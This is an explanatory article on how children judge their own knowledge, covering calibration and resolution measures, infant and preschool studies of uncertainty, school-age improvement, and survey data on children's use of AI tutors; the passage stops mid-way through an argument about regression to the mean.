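# Children's Metacognition and Always-Available AI Tutors

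## What is a child's self-assessment, and how is it measured?

Self-assessment is a person's judgement of what they know or can do. Children improve at it over many years, as they learn to tell what they know from what they only think they know. They use such judgements constantly. For example, a nine-year-old who writes 54 as the answer to 7 × 8 can go on to the next problem, check her answer by adding 7 to 7 × 7, or ask somebody. Her choice depends largely on how sure she feels, and it will be a good choice only if her confidence is related to whether she is right.

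A child who wanted help used to have to find a parent who wasn't busy, wait to see a teacher, or risk being laughed at by a friend. Many children can now ask a chatbot at any hour without trying anyone's patience. This might make a child worse at judging what she can do by herself, because she seldom finds out. It might also make her better at it, if the chatbot has her guess first and then shows her how good the guess was. Telling these outcomes apart takes some vocabulary and a little arithmetic.

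### Monitoring and control

The psychologist John Flavell, who introduced much of the field's vocabulary in the 1970s, described metacognition roughly as thinking about one's own thinking. In practice the word covers both judging one's thinking and directing it, as when the girl notices that she is unsure of 54 and decides to check.

Most researchers use the framework from *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990), in which the mind works at two levels. At the object level, a person does the task itself, such as recalling 7 × 8. At the meta-level, they keep a running model of how the task is going. Monitoring is the flow of information from the task to the model. Control is the flow from the model to the task, which starts an action, keeps it going or ends it. Nelson and Narens compared monitoring to listening through a telephone handset and control to speaking into it. Control provides no information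 about the task, so a person who doesn't monitor the task controls it without knowing how it is going.

Nelson and Narens wanted psychologists to examine introspection for distortions, as an optician examines a telescope, rather than trust it as an early astronomer trusted the telescope. A child who says "I'm sure" may be wrong, but the self-assessment still matters because the child acts on it.

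In Nelson and Narens's account of studying, a learner sets a target, the degree of mastery that the coming test seems to require. After each attempt at an item, she judges how well she knows it, and she keeps studying, perhaps with another method, until her judgement reaches the target. An inflated judgement therefore makes her stop too early. In one experiment they describe, college students were told to study each item until they were sure they would recall it. On the test they recalled 49%. They had only one turn at each item, which is not how people usually learn things thoroughly, but even with long practice at studying, these adults stopped too soon.

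Monitoring is also more than one skill. A learner may predict how hard something will be to learn, predict whether she will remember it later, or say how confident she is in an answer she has just given. Nelson and Narens reported that these kinds of prediction correlate only weakly with one another. Early results from Nelson's laboratory also suggested that people predict better if they wait a little before judging. Someone who has just read an answer still holds it in short-term memory and can easily mistake that for having learned it.

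### Tools, help and tutors

One form of metacognitive control is cognitive offloading, which means using something external, such as a list, a calculator or a chatbot, to reduce mental work. A child who asks for help may offload nearly all of a problem or hardly any of it. In instrumental help-seeking, she wants a hint or an explanation so that she can do the work herself ("How do I get from 7 × 7 to 7 × 8?"). In executive help-seeking, she wants the finished answer ("What is 7 × 8?"). Executive help-seeking can be sensible, since plenty of answers are not worth learning to produce, but the child practises less and learns little about whether she could have managed on her own.

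After a child asks a question, she must decide whether to believe the answer. Psychologists use the term "selective trust" when children believe some sources more than others because of cues such as past accuracy or a confident manner. In their experiments, the "informant" is whoever or whatever tells the child something.

An AI tutor is a new sort of informant. It is built on a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, and helps a learner through conversation. *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*, by Barnard, Fesler and Loeb, lists tutoring first among the promises of the new classroom systems. Some products, such as Khan Academy's Khanmigo, are built for tutoring, but a general chatbot does the same job when a child uses it that way. The important difference between them is often the guardrails, the instructions or rules that make a tutor give hints and questions rather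 than answers. Guardrails push a child from executive towards instrumental help-seeking, at least for as long as she stays with that tutor.

### Calibration and resolution

Researchers measure how well a child judges herself by comparing her answers with her confidence in each one. One measure, calibration, is how closely her average confidence matches the share of answers she gets right, and any gap is overconfidence or underconfidence. The other, resolution, is how much more confident she is in her right answers than in her wrong ones. Eberhart, Murayama and colleagues, in *Metacognitive monitoring in early elementary school-aged children*, call roughly the same two measures absolute and relative accuracy, and point out that either can be high while the other is low.

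Suppose three children each do ten problems and get six right. Child A is 90% sure of every answer. Child B is 80% sure of the six right answers and 30% sure of the four wrong ones, an average of 60%. Child C is 60% sure of every answer.

| Child | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Average confidence | Overconfidence | Resolution | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 90% | 30 points | 0 points | undefined |
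| B | 80% | 30% | 60% | 0 points | 50 points | 1 |
| C | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 points | 0 points | undefined |

B and C look equally good on calibration, but they differ in how well they can find their mistakes. Suppose all three children have time to check some of their work, and they recheck any answer they are less than 50% sure of. B rechecks exactly the four wrong answers, while A and C recheck nothing. With a 70% cutoff, C would recheck all ten. C knows how many answers are wrong but not which ones, so the knowledge is hard to use.

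B is not a perfect judge either. All the answers B was 80% sure of were right, and all the answers B was 30% sure of were wrong. B was underconfident about the first group and overconfident about the second, and the errors cancelled out in the average. Some scoring rules detect these errors, and those rules matter for designing a tutor.

The last column is a common way of putting a number on resolution. The gamma correlation takes every possible pair of one right and one wrong answer and looks at which of the two had the higher confidence. With *C* for the pairs in which the right answer had more, and *D* for the pairs in which the wrong one did,

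gamma = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*).

Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. B is more confident in the right answer in all 24, so gamma is 24/24, or 1. Gamma uses only the order of the judgements, so it can compare a cautious child who says 40% and 45% with a bold one who says 20% and 95%, and the steps on the scale need not stand for percentages. But it ignores the size of the differences, so a child who is 61% sure of every right answer and 60% sure of every wrong one also scores 1. The formula also leaves out ties. For A and C every pair is a tie, so the formula gives 0/0 and gamma has no value, which is different from a gamma of zero. This is a problem in practice, because a researcher who leaves such children out of the analysis leaves out the ones who make no distinctions.

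### With the tutor and without it

If child A gets nine out of ten problems right with an AI tutor's help, and is still 90% sure of every answer, then A is perfectly calibrated by the arithmetic above. A's calibration improved only because the score rose, not because A's judgement changed.

If A learned nothing from the session, A still gets six out of ten alone, and a confidence of 90% overstates A's unassisted ability by 30 points. If A learned enough from the tutor to get seven right alone, the overstatement is 20 points. The tutored work doesn't show which is true. Finding out requires a delayed unassisted test, meaning a test some time after practice with no tool available. It also requires a question about unassisted work, such as "How many of these would you get right tomorrow on your own?", because a child who is asked "How sure are you that this answer is correct?" about tutored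 work is assessing the child and tutor together.

A child needs to know what she can do alone, even if the tutor will be there tomorrow. The joint judgement is enough for some purposes, and an accountant has little need to know how well she adds without a spreadsheet. But a child sits examinations alone, and she needs some idea of her own ability to decide whether to ask for help at all. She also needs it when the tutor is wrong. In the example, one of the ten answers is still incorrect, and A cannot pick it out because she is equally sure of all ten. Nor can a child rely on the tutor's tone to tell when it might be wrong. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence*, which draws on studies up to 2025, language models asked for a confidence rating tend to overstate their accuracy, much as people do, and often do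 not express uncertainty unless asked.

### Testing children who cannot give a percentage

A five-year-old cannot give her confidence as a percentage, so researchers use picture scales, such as a row of faces from doubtful to delighted, and the child points to one after each answer. Eberhart and colleagues cite work in which four-year-olds could already use such a scale to show how confident they were of recognising pairs of pictures they had learned, and other work in which six-year-olds judged their own performance fairly accurately. Faces measure resolution better than calibration. A child who points to a happier face when she is right can tell her right answers from her wrong ones, but no one knows what percentage the second-happiest face stands for.

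Other methods need no rating scale. In an opt-out task, the child may skip a question, often for a small sure reward or to avoid a mistake. On some trials, she has to answer. If she does better on the questions she chose to answer than on the ones she had to, she was skipping the ones she would have got wrong. In a help-seeking task, a helper is available on some trials, and the researcher checks whether the child asks for help mostly on problems that she fails when alone. Researchers have used versions of this task with infants who cannot yet talk. Both tasks measure monitoring and control at once, which makes the results harder to interpret. A child who never asks for help may not notice her uncertainty, or may notice it but be too shy to ask.

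Researchers can also watch a child work. They give her a construction task with a plan to follow and count how often she looks back at the plan or reviews what she has built. Because nobody prompts her, this comes closer to what she does in ordinary life. Studies of this kind have found three- to five-year-olds reviewing their own progress.

The methods do not all measure the same thing. Eberhart and colleagues gave 53 elementary-school children two computer tasks, in which the children judged their own memory or their own reaction times, and two construction tasks. Children who monitored a lot in one construction task tended to do so in the other, but those with good resolution on the memory task did not tend to have good resolution on the reaction-time task. A modest link can easily go undetected in a sample of 53, but studies of undergraduates have mostly found the same. In one of those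 studies, resolution did not carry over from one subject to another, though the tendency to over- or underestimate oneself did. A trial that measures self-assessment only in fractions may therefore provide little information about a child's resolution in reading.

### How many children use AI for schoolwork

Most teenagers in the United States now use AI for schoolwork, though estimates vary with the survey and its wording. McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *How Teens Use and View AI*, surveyed 1,458 people aged 13 to 17 for the Pew Research Center in autumn 2025. They found that 54% had used a chatbot for help with schoolwork, and 10% did all or most of their schoolwork that way. Common Sense Media's *Schoolwork and Skills That Matter* (2026), based on a spring 2026 survey, reports that 70% of the same age group used AI tools for schoolwork. Some of the difference is probably growth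 in use, and some is wording, since the later survey counted more than chatbots. Adair, Congiusta and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in High School Student, Parent, and Teacher Attitudes*, give a higher estimate of 84% among high-school students.

Repeated surveys by one organisation are better evidence of a trend. Prothero (2026), in *Students Are Worried That AI Will Hurt Their Critical Thinking Skills*, reports results from the research institute RAND: between May and December 2025 the share using AI for homework rose from 30% to 46% in middle school and from 49% to 60% in high school. (K-12 Dive, a trade news site, gives the last figure as 63%.)

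AI use is nearly as common among younger children. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) covers 1,204 children aged 9 to 17. Among those aged 9 to 12, 81% had used AI, counting the summaries at the top of search results, and 74% of those users (about 60% of the age group) had used it for schoolwork. When asked whom they would turn to first for help with schoolwork, 14% of the 9- to 12-year-olds chose a chatbot, compared with 38% of those aged 16 and 17. None of these surveys included children under nine.

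In Common Sense Media's spring survey, 68% of the teenagers who used AI for schoolwork used general tools such as ChatGPT, and only 14% used purpose-built tutors. Many sought both kinds of help: 77% had used AI for ideas, feedback or checking, and 63% had got an answer from it, including 25% who had used the answer unchanged. Two-thirds agreed that AI helps them understand their schoolwork and not just finish it faster, while 39% felt they were missing out on learning. Both of these views are self-assessments, and the survey included no test of what the teenagers could do without AI.

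## When do children first notice that they do not know?

Infants act on uncertainty before they can talk about it. By 20 months, some turn to a parent for help when they have forgotten where a toy is. Yet when asked directly, many four-year-olds say they know which toy is in a closed box, even though they have had no way to find out. Psychologists disagree about how to explain both findings, and about whether the infants are judging their own knowledge.

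### Asking a parent for help

Goupil, Romand-Monnier and Kouider (2016), in *Infants ask for help when they know they don’t know*, tested 80 infants aged 20 months. An experimenter put a toy under one of two boxes, hid the boxes behind a curtain for 3, 6, 9 or 12 seconds, and then asked the infant to point to the box with the toy. On other trials the experimenter hid the toy with the curtain already closed, so the infant could only guess.

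Half of the infants had learned during practice that they could get help. After the experimenter hid the toy out of the infant's sight, the parent waited for the infant to look them in the eye and then pushed the correct box forward. The other half did not learn this, and their parents did not respond to them during the game.

When they pointed, the infants who could ask for help chose the right box 66% of the time, compared with 56% for the others and 50% expected from guessing. Both groups pointed to the right box on about the same share of all trials, but the infants who could ask for help pointed to the wrong one less often. They seem to have asked mostly when they would otherwise have been wrong. If they had asked at random, they would also have given fewer right answers, and if playing with a parent had simply made them try harder, they would have given more.

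They also asked for help more often when they had not seen the experimenter hide the toy. When they had seen it hidden, they asked more often after longer delays. During practice, they had learned to ask only about toys hidden out of sight, so asking about a toy whose location they had seen and forgotten went beyond their training. On trials where they had seen the toy hidden, accuracy was 69% with help available and 57% without.

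Fourteen of the 40 infants who could ask for help never did. They were right 56% of the time, the same as the infants who could not ask, while those who asked were right on 72% of the choices they made themselves. The 14 may have been overconfident, or they may not have understood that they could ask. Goupil and colleagues left out another 51 infants, 21 of them because they did not point to a box during practice, so the results apply to infants who could follow the game.

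### Sticking with a choice or dropping it

An infant could react to a long delay without judging her own memory, so a stricter test compares right and wrong choices after the same delay. *Behavioral and Neural Indices of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Preverbal Infants* (Goupil and Kouider, 2016) reports such a test with 18-month-olds. In one experiment, 29 infants pointed to a box and then received it, but any toy inside was in a pocket they could not reach. After a 3-second delay, the infants searched longer when they had chosen the right box than when they had chosen the wrong one. This difference disappeared after longer delays, when their pointing was not reliably better than guessing.

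In another experiment, 22 infants sometimes received a box they could not open. They could ask a parent to open it or reach for the other box. They tended to stick with correct choices and abandon wrong ones, again only after the 3-second delay.

Twelve-month-olds do not point reliably, so Goupil and Kouider tracked the eyes of 55 of them. A face flashed on one side of a screen and came back in the same place after a pause. When the flash was long enough to see, infants who had looked to the correct side waited there longer than infants who had looked to the wrong side. Scalp electrodes also picked up a stronger signal after wrong looks. It resembled a signal that follows mistakes in adults, but it came about 0.4 seconds after the look rather than 0.1. The infants did not show a later signal that occurs when adults consciously notice their errors, but their eye movements may have masked it.

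The infants persisted more when they were right, so their behaviour had some resolution. This doesn't show that they were evaluating their memories, because a strong memory might both guide the pointing and keep the infant searching, with no judgement in between. Goupil and Kouider reply that the infants should then have searched for less time as the delay grew, and they did not. The reply is fair, but a modest decline could easily go undetected in a sample of 29.

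### Shrugs, "I don't know" and questions

Around the age of two, children begin to tell other people that they don't know something. The review *Gestural and Prosodic Development Act as Sister Systems* describes a study in which researchers recorded 64 American children every four months from 14 to 42 months of age. By 22 months, a fifth of the children had turned up their palms to show that they did not know something, and by 42 months almost half had. Spoken statements such as "I don't know" appeared between 22 and 26 months and then became much more common. The gesture figures include only what children did during the recordings, so they probably understate how many could make the gesture.

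Toddlers also try to fill gaps in their knowledge. Helming, O'Madagain and Tomasello (2024) cite a study in which 30-month-olds who had not seen where an adult hid an object looked for more information before choosing. Once children can ask questions, they can get information from other people. *Children's questions*, a monograph on preschoolers, proposes that asking helps them learn because the answer arrives when they have noticed a gap and are ready to take it in. A child who asks a chatbot "why?" gets this benefit too, if the answer is good.

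These signs are easy to over-interpret. A toddler may pick up "I don't know" as a stock reply, and children ask questions to keep a conversation going as well as to learn. The signs are more convincing when they vary with what the child has seen. Kim, Paulus and colleagues (2016), in *Young Children's Sensitivity to Their Own Ignorance in Informing Others*, counted shrugs, head-shakes, tilted heads and averted looks while they asked children about a toy in a box. Four-year-olds made more of these gestures when they had not seen which toy went in, while three-year-olds made about as many either way.

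### Hard colours, blurred pictures and unsure faces

By the age of three or four, children can play games with dozens of trials, so researchers can check whether they ask for help on the hard ones. *Uncertainty Monitoring by Young Children in a Computerized Task* (Beran, Decker and colleagues, 2012) adapted a task from research on monkeys. Children handed out presents on a computer, blue ones to a boy mouse and pink ones to a girl mouse. The presents came in 20 shades, and those near the middle were hard to classify. A child who was unsure could give the present to a helper, who passed it to the correct mouse. Children earned a sticker for every five presents, whatever they did with them, so asking for help brought no extra reward.

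The 17 children in the analysis, from a group averaging about four and a half years old, asked for help most on the shades that they most often got wrong. But they were not very precise, using the helper across roughly the middle third of the range, more broadly than adults or monkeys usually do. The task also has a weakness as a test of monitoring, because a sad face followed each mistake, so a child could have learned to avoid purplish presents without considering how sure she was.

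Bernard, Proust and Clément (2015), in *Procedural Metacognition and False Belief Understanding in 3- to 5-Year-Old Children*, gave no such feedback during the test. They showed 82 children pictures broken up into coarse tiles. The children pressed a green button to name a picture or a red one to skip it, and later had to name every picture. They correctly named 71% of the pictures they had chosen to name and only 7% of those they had skipped. Three-year-olds distinguished the pictures they could name from those they couldn't about as well as five-year-olds did.

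Young children find it harder to rate their confidence in a memory. Hembacher and Ghetti showed three- to five-year-olds 30 drawings, then showed them pairs of drawings and asked which one in each pair they had seen before. After each choice, the child pointed to one of three pictures of a child who looked unsure, fairly sure or very sure. Winsor, Flowe and colleagues later replotted the data in *Child Witness Expressions of Certainty Are Informative* (2021) to show how often the children were right at each level of confidence.

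| Age | Correct when unsure | Correct when very sure |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 84% | about 84% |
| 4 | 68% | 86% |
| 5 | 69% | about 93% |

Three-year-olds' confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy. They chose correctly most of the time, so poor memory was not the reason. By five, children were usually right when they pointed to the confident picture, though even when they pointed to the unsure picture they were right more often than the 50% expected from guessing.

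Three is not a fixed threshold, however. Bernard and colleagues describe an experiment by Lyons and Ghetti in which even three-year-olds, after training with the scale, reported less confidence in their wrong answers about degraded pictures than in their correct ones. Children's confidence in their memories takes longer to become informative, perhaps because a weak memory is harder to notice than a blurred picture.

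### Claiming to know what is in the box

Children fail most strikingly on a task that needs hardly any memory. In *Escape From Metaignorance*, Rohwer, Kloo and Perner (2012) tested 92 children, nearly all aged three to seven. In the version they call partial exposure, the experimenter showed the child two toys, hid one of them in a box behind a screen, and asked, "Do you know now which toy is inside or do you not know?" A child who said yes then had to name the toy and say whether she really knew or was just guessing. In other versions, the child saw no toys beforehand or saw what was in the box.

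Each child did each version twice. When they had seen no toys beforehand, 79 of the 92 children said both times that they did not know. When they had seen two toys, only 47 did, and 33 claimed both times to know. The younger children made most of the errors. *Knowing minds* (Kloo, Sodian and colleagues, 2020) reports that more than 60% of children up to the age of five claimed to know in this version, and about 90% of those stood by the claim when the experimenter asked if they were guessing.

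One explanation Rohwer and colleagues consider is that children check whether a plausible answer comes to mind. After seeing a pig and a ball, they can easily think "ball", and they may mistake that ease for knowledge. Another is that they think a choice between two toys carries little risk of error. If so, seeing more toys should make them more cautious, but in a second experiment with 101 children, those under five responded in much the same way to larger sets. This favours the first explanation.

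This explanation also fits the children's success with the tiled pictures. When a picture is too coarse to recognise, no name comes to mind, and a child who follows the rule "if I have an answer, I know" will correctly skip it. The same rule fails for the box because an answer comes to mind whether or not she knows. Older children can make this mistake too. A nine-year-old who answers 54 to 7 × 8 may feel sure because the number came quickly.

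Another possibility is that young children misunderstand the question. Perner (2011), in *Metacognition of Ignorance*, asked whether they have trouble with what words like "know" mean or are unaware of what they don't know. Kim and colleagues found some evidence that children's responses depend on how they are asked. They told 36 three- and four-year-olds that an adult called Max wanted to know what was in a box, and that the children could tell him or let the experimenter do it. The children agreed to tell Max on 63% of trials when they had seen the toy go in, 47% when they had seen two toys that might be inside, and 33% when they had seen no toy. But when later asked whether they knew which of two toys was inside, the same children tended to say yes.

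Rohwer and colleagues also made children name a toy, and most of those who claimed to know kept to their claim. This suggests that children don't say "yes, I know" just because it is easier than committing to a particular toy, as they must when telling Max. They may care more about being right when somebody else is relying on them.

### Three-year-olds who admit they don't know

*Three‐year‐old Children Make Explicit Metacognitive Judgments* (Meyer, Proft and colleagues, 2026) tested that idea in four preregistered studies with 195 children. An experimenter hid one of three toy animals in a box and left. A partner, who would win a sticker for naming the animal, then asked the child for help. On some trials the child had seen the animal through a clear window in the box, and on others the window was blurred or replaced by an opaque wall. In the stricter studies, the partner asked "Do you know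 which animal it is?", and children had to deny knowing explicitly, so a shrug didn't count.

| Who asked | Child's view when ignorant | Age | Admitted ignorance | Denied knowing after a clear view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner who needed the answer | Blurred window | 3 | 81% | 2% |
| Partner who needed the answer | Blurred window | 5 | 61% | 6% |
| Partner who needed the answer | Opaque wall | 3 | 63% | 3% |
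| Experimenter who hid the animal | Opaque wall | 3 | 45% | 5% |

Three-year-olds had admitted ignorance on 22% of such trials in the study by Rohwer and colleagues and on 30% in the one by Kim and colleagues. Every figure in the table is well above both.

*Children Change Their Answers in Response to Neutral Follow-Up Questions* (Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues, 2020) reports that children sometimes change an answer merely because an adult asks again. This could have inflated the results, because a child who said "lion" and then heard "Do you know this?" might have taken the question as a hint to say no. Meyer and colleagues therefore checked when children admitted that they didn't know. With the partner, about 90% of the admissions came in reply to the first question. Children took back a guess on only five trials, and claimed to know and then admitted that they didn't on three. When the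 experimenter asked, about 70% of the admissions came at once, so the follow-up question cannot explain much of the result.

Whether the partner made the difference is less clear. Three-year-olds admitted ignorance more often to the partner than to the experimenter, but in the closest comparison the gap was not statistically significant. Other features of the game may have helped. The box had a clear side and an obscured side, which made the contrast between knowing and not knowing easy to see, and the warm-up taught children that they could say they didn't know. Five-year-olds also admitted ignorance less often than three-year-olds in the blurred-window study, which is odd. Still, the experiments show that some three-year-olds can say they don't know even when they have a few possible answers in mind.

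### Do the infants know that they don't know?

Perner defines metacognition as reflecting on one's own mental states. By that definition, an infant who turns to her parent shows metacognition only if she represents something like "I don't know where the toy is". A sceptic can explain her behaviour more simply: no box attracts her, so she hesitates, and she has learned that looking at her parent helps. Bees, rats and monkeys also put off difficult choices or look for more information, so anyone who credits infants with metacognition on this evidence has some reason to credit bees with it.

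Goupil and colleagues reply that hesitation alone cannot explain the results. Infants who had not learned that they could get help sometimes glanced at their parents too, but no more often on hard trials than on easy ones. Infants who had learned this did not ask for help more often as the session went on, which they would have done if they were gradually learning which trials to avoid. Goupil and colleagues also make the much bigger claim that infants who communicate their uncertainty must be consciously experiencing it. But an infant who looks at her parent may be asking for the toy rather than reporting on her memory.

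Bernard and colleagues take a middle position, which they call procedural metacognition. The child uses a feeling of ease or difficulty to decide whether to go ahead, and she needs no concept of knowledge to do this. In Nelson and Narens's terms, she monitors the task and controls what she does, but her model of the task need not represent her as knowing or not knowing.

If this is right, skipping hard questions and talking about one's own ignorance should draw on different abilities, and there is some evidence that they do. Bernard and colleagues also tested whether children understood that a person can believe something false, which requires thinking about beliefs themselves. Among the 68 children with usable results, this understanding was unrelated to how well they chose which pictures to skip. But Kloo and colleagues followed 67 children and found that those with a better early understanding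 of other people's perspectives and beliefs did better on the partial-ignorance task just before they turned six, even after allowing for verbal ability and self-control. The comparison is only suggestive, because the tasks differed in many ways and a sample of 68 could miss a weak link.

Helming and colleagues point to another limit of the research on toddlers. Asking for help or seeking information shows that a child recognises something is missing, but not that she can doubt a belief she already holds. The 18-month-olds who abandoned the box they had chosen come closer to showing this kind of doubt, though some of their wrong choices were probably guesses rather than beliefs.

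The early behaviour may nevertheless be a step towards the later ability. In *Two-year-olds’ visual exploration of response options during memory decisions predicts metamemory monitoring* (Leckey, Selmeczy and Ghetti, 2025), 176 two-year-olds picked out pictures they had seen before, and 157 of them took another test a year later with a confidence scale. Two-year-olds who looked back and forth more between the pictures had better resolution at three, even after the researchers allowed for their memory. Those who answered faster also had better resolution, although the researchers had predicted the opposite. The three-year-olds as a group were still no more confident when right than when wrong, so these two behaviours predicted which children were starting to develop the skill early. How much the two-year-olds talked about mental states did not predict this.

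## How does self-assessment improve during the school years?

Between the ages of about five and twelve, children become less overconfident and better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. They also act on their doubts more often, for example by crossing out a weak answer. *Children's overestimation of performance across age, task, and historical time* (Xia, Poorthuis and Thomaes, 2024) combined 43 articles covering 4,277 children, in samples with average ages from 4 to 12. On average, the children predicted 1.3 times their actual performance, so a child who could remember six words would expect to remember about eight. Samples of older children overestimated less. Overestimation was also greater in more recent samples, though it isn't obvious why.

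### Doubting the wrong answers

In *Choice latency as a cue for children's subjective confidence*, Koriat and Ackerman (2010) asked 60 Israeli children 40 general-knowledge questions, each with two possible answers. After each choice, the children slid a pointer along a scale from cold to hot to show how sure they were, and the researchers converted the position to a percentage.

| Grade | Average age | Right answers | Average confidence | Overconfidence | Resolution (gamma) |
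|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 7.9 | 73.8% | 79.3% | 5.5 points | 0.48 |
| 3rd | 9.0 | 78.8% | 77.1% | −1.7 points | 0.58 |
| 5th | 11.1 | 85.2% | 82.2% | −3.0 points | 0.74 |

Average confidence was about the same in all three grades. Second-graders were overconfident and the older children were not, mainly because the older children knew more of the answers. Resolution, or how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, did improve. When a child gave different ratings to a right answer and a wrong one, second-graders were surer of the right one about 74% of the time and fifth-graders about 87%. *Response Latency as a Predictor of the Accuracy of Children’s Reports* (Ackerman and Koriat, 2011) describes a similar trend in research on child eyewitnesses, whose confidence generally becomes a better guide to their accuracy as they get older.

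Some of the rise may come from children guessing less as they get older. With two options, a child who has no idea is right half the time, and a lucky guess feels the same as an unlucky one. If children either know an answer or guess, second-graders who get 74% right know 48% of the answers and guess another 26% correctly, so about a third of their right answers are lucky guesses. For the fifth-graders, the share is less than a fifth. Fifth-graders would therefore find it easier to tell their right answers from their wrong ones even if they were no better at noticing doubt.

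Steiner, van Loon and colleagues (2019), in *Development of Children's monitoring and control when learning from texts*, largely avoided this problem. They tested 302 second- and fourth-graders twice, six months apart, on short texts about subjects such as bees and deserts. The fourth-graders got harder texts and questions, so the two grades scored about the same. Half of the questions needed a written answer, which is hard to get right by guessing. Fourth-graders were less confident than second-graders in their wrong written answers (an average of 3.8 against 4.4 on a seven-point scale), but about as confident in their right ones (5.3 against 5.4).

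Over the six months, confidence in wrong written answers also fell, from 4.4 to 3.7, while confidence in right ones hardly changed. Practice with this kind of test may explain some of that change, but it cannot explain the difference between the grades, since both had the same amount.

At first, the children could barely tell their right answers from their wrong ones on true-false questions (gamma was 0.07 in both grades). They got about 57% right, which by the same calculation means that three-quarters of their right answers were lucky guesses. Steiner and colleagues suggest another reason. A true-false question shows children a possible answer, and they may mistake its familiarity for knowledge.

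Children with better resolution than their classmates on the written answers did not tend to still be ahead of them six months later, although their test scores were fairly stable. The skill may be more stable than this suggests, because a gamma based on a dozen questions is very noisy. A teacher would need many more questions to tell whether one pupil was improving.

### Acting on doubt

After the test, Steiner and colleagues let the children cross out answers. An answer they kept earned one point if it was right and lost three if it was wrong, and a crossed-out answer scored nothing. If *p* is the chance that an answer is right, keeping it earns on average

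*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3,

so a child should keep only answers that she is more than 75% sure of. Second-graders kept 55% of their wrong written answers and fourth-graders kept 38%. The fourth-graders also gave up slightly more right answers, keeping 72% of them against 77%, which is a small price under these rules.

Younger children can use their doubts too, though not always to their advantage. In a second experiment, Koriat and Ackerman let 20 second-graders withhold answers in a game that gave a point for each right answer and took one away for each wrong one. Six children withheld nothing. The other 14 got 77% of their submitted answers right, compared with 59% of those they withheld. They had picked out their weaker answers but had not worked out that withholding them would lower their scores. In this game, an answer with a 59% chance of being right gains about 0.17 points on average,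 and a pure guess breaks even.

Children should also use their doubts to decide what to study. In *Why are Children Overconfident?*, Van Loon, de Bruin and colleagues (2017) had 167 Dutch children aged 7 to 12 study 20 difficult concepts, predict which meanings they would remember, and mark the concepts they wanted to study again. The children did not get to restudy anything, so the experiment measured only their choices, and overconfidence led to worse choices at every age.

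Choosing what to study is still hard in adolescence. Steiner and colleagues describe an experiment in which secondary-school students read three texts, took a test, and then reread one of the texts before a final test. Students improved significantly when the researchers gave them the text they had done worst on, but those who chose for themselves improved only marginally.

Monitoring may also become more general with age. Urban and Urban (2021), in *Anchoring Effect of Performance Feedback on Accuracy of Metacognitive Monitoring*, cite research suggesting that between the ages of 8 and 15, children who judge their own performance accurately on one kind of task become more likely to do so on others. This is hard to reconcile with the studies of undergraduates described earlier, most of which found that resolution did not carry over between tasks.

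### How quickly an answer comes

People infer how likely they are to be right from cues, such as how quickly or easily an answer comes to mind, because they cannot inspect a memory to see whether it is true. Koriat and Ackerman timed each choice in their first experiment and found that children in every grade were more confident in their quick answers. The correlation between speed and confidence, measured with gamma, rose from 0.30 in second grade to 0.54 in fifth. The correlation between speed and accuracy rose even more, from 0.24 to 0.65. So the older children relied more on speed, and speed was also a better guide for them.

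Children's use of speed as a cue accounts for much of the improvement with age. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.32 in second grade and 0.45 in fifth. When Koriat and Ackerman removed the part that speed could explain, the correlations fell to 0.29 and 0.33. Most of the correlation remained, so children must use other cues, but the difference between the grades nearly disappeared.

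The reason speed becomes more informative is less clear. The second-graders took about ten seconds to choose and the fifth-graders about four and a half. The younger children probably spent some of that time reading the two answers and working the mouse, which would have little to do with whether they knew the answer.

A child can use this cue without knowing that she does. In earlier work that Koriat and Ackerman describe, children were less confident of remembering items that had taken them more tries to learn, but when asked, they did not say such items were harder to remember. Koriat and Ackerman suggest that children gradually pick up the connection by seeing how their answers turn out, much as infants learn to use cues to depth.

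Other people can hear some of these cues. In *Do Young Children Use Verbal Disfluency as a Cue*, West, Baer and colleagues (2025) recorded five- to eight-year-olds answering questions about animals and making visual comparisons. Pauses, "umm" and phrases such as "I think" predicted both whether a child was right and how confident she said she was.

Cues mislead when an answer comes easily for a reason other than being right. In one experiment, adults who had recently seen possible answers to general-knowledge questions gave those answers faster and more confidently. Something similar could happen to the girl who writes 54 for 7 × 8 if she has often practised 54 as the answer to 6 × 9.

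Older children can be more easily misled by poor evidence about their own learning than younger ones. Van Loon and colleagues asked children to write their own example sentence for each concept before predicting whether they would remember its meaning. Older children were more overconfident about a concept when they had written a sentence, even though a child can write a sentence around a wrong meaning. The youngest were overconfident whether or not they had written one. The older children had learned to use evidence about their learning, but having written a sentence was a poor sign that they knew the meaning.

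In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, third- and fourth-graders knew they would get no credit when they could not think of an answer, but expected full credit for most of their wrong answers. Preschoolers seem to make the same mistake about the toy in the closed box.

### Does overconfidence help children learn?

A child who knew exactly how bad she was at reading might give up, so overconfidence may do some good. The best-known evidence comes from *The adaptive nature of children's overestimation in a strategic memory task* (Shin, Bjorklund and Beck, 2007). Children in kindergarten, first grade and third grade learned several sets of items, and predicted before each set how many they would recall. The researchers divided them into high and low overestimators based on their first two predictions, then compared recall on the fourth and fifth sets with recall on the first two.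 In every grade, the high overestimators gained more or lost less than the low overestimators.

Shin and colleagues took this as a sign that overestimation is adaptive. But the groups' use of memory strategies changed in much the same way, so it was unclear how confidence could have helped. Later researchers still often cited the study when writing that some overconfidence might help children persist.

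The comparison has a statistical flaw, which two imaginary children can illustrate. Both usually recall five words from a list, and both predict seven.

| Child | Prediction | First list | Overestimate | Label | Later list | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 7 | 3 | 4 | Highly overconfident | 5 | +2 |
| E | 7 | 7 | 0 | Less overconfident | 5 | −2 |

D scored low on the first list by chance, perhaps because a door slammed, and E scored high by luck. On the later list, both recall their usual five. Overconfidence seems to have helped D and realism seems to have hurt E, though their memories and predictions are identical. This is regression to the mean, the tendency for an unusually low or high score to be followed by a more ordinary one.

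The flaw does not depend on these particular numbers. Write *P* for a child's prediction, *R*₁ for her first recall score and *R*₂ for her later one. Then

overconfidence = *P* − *R*₁

change = *R*₂ − *R*₁.

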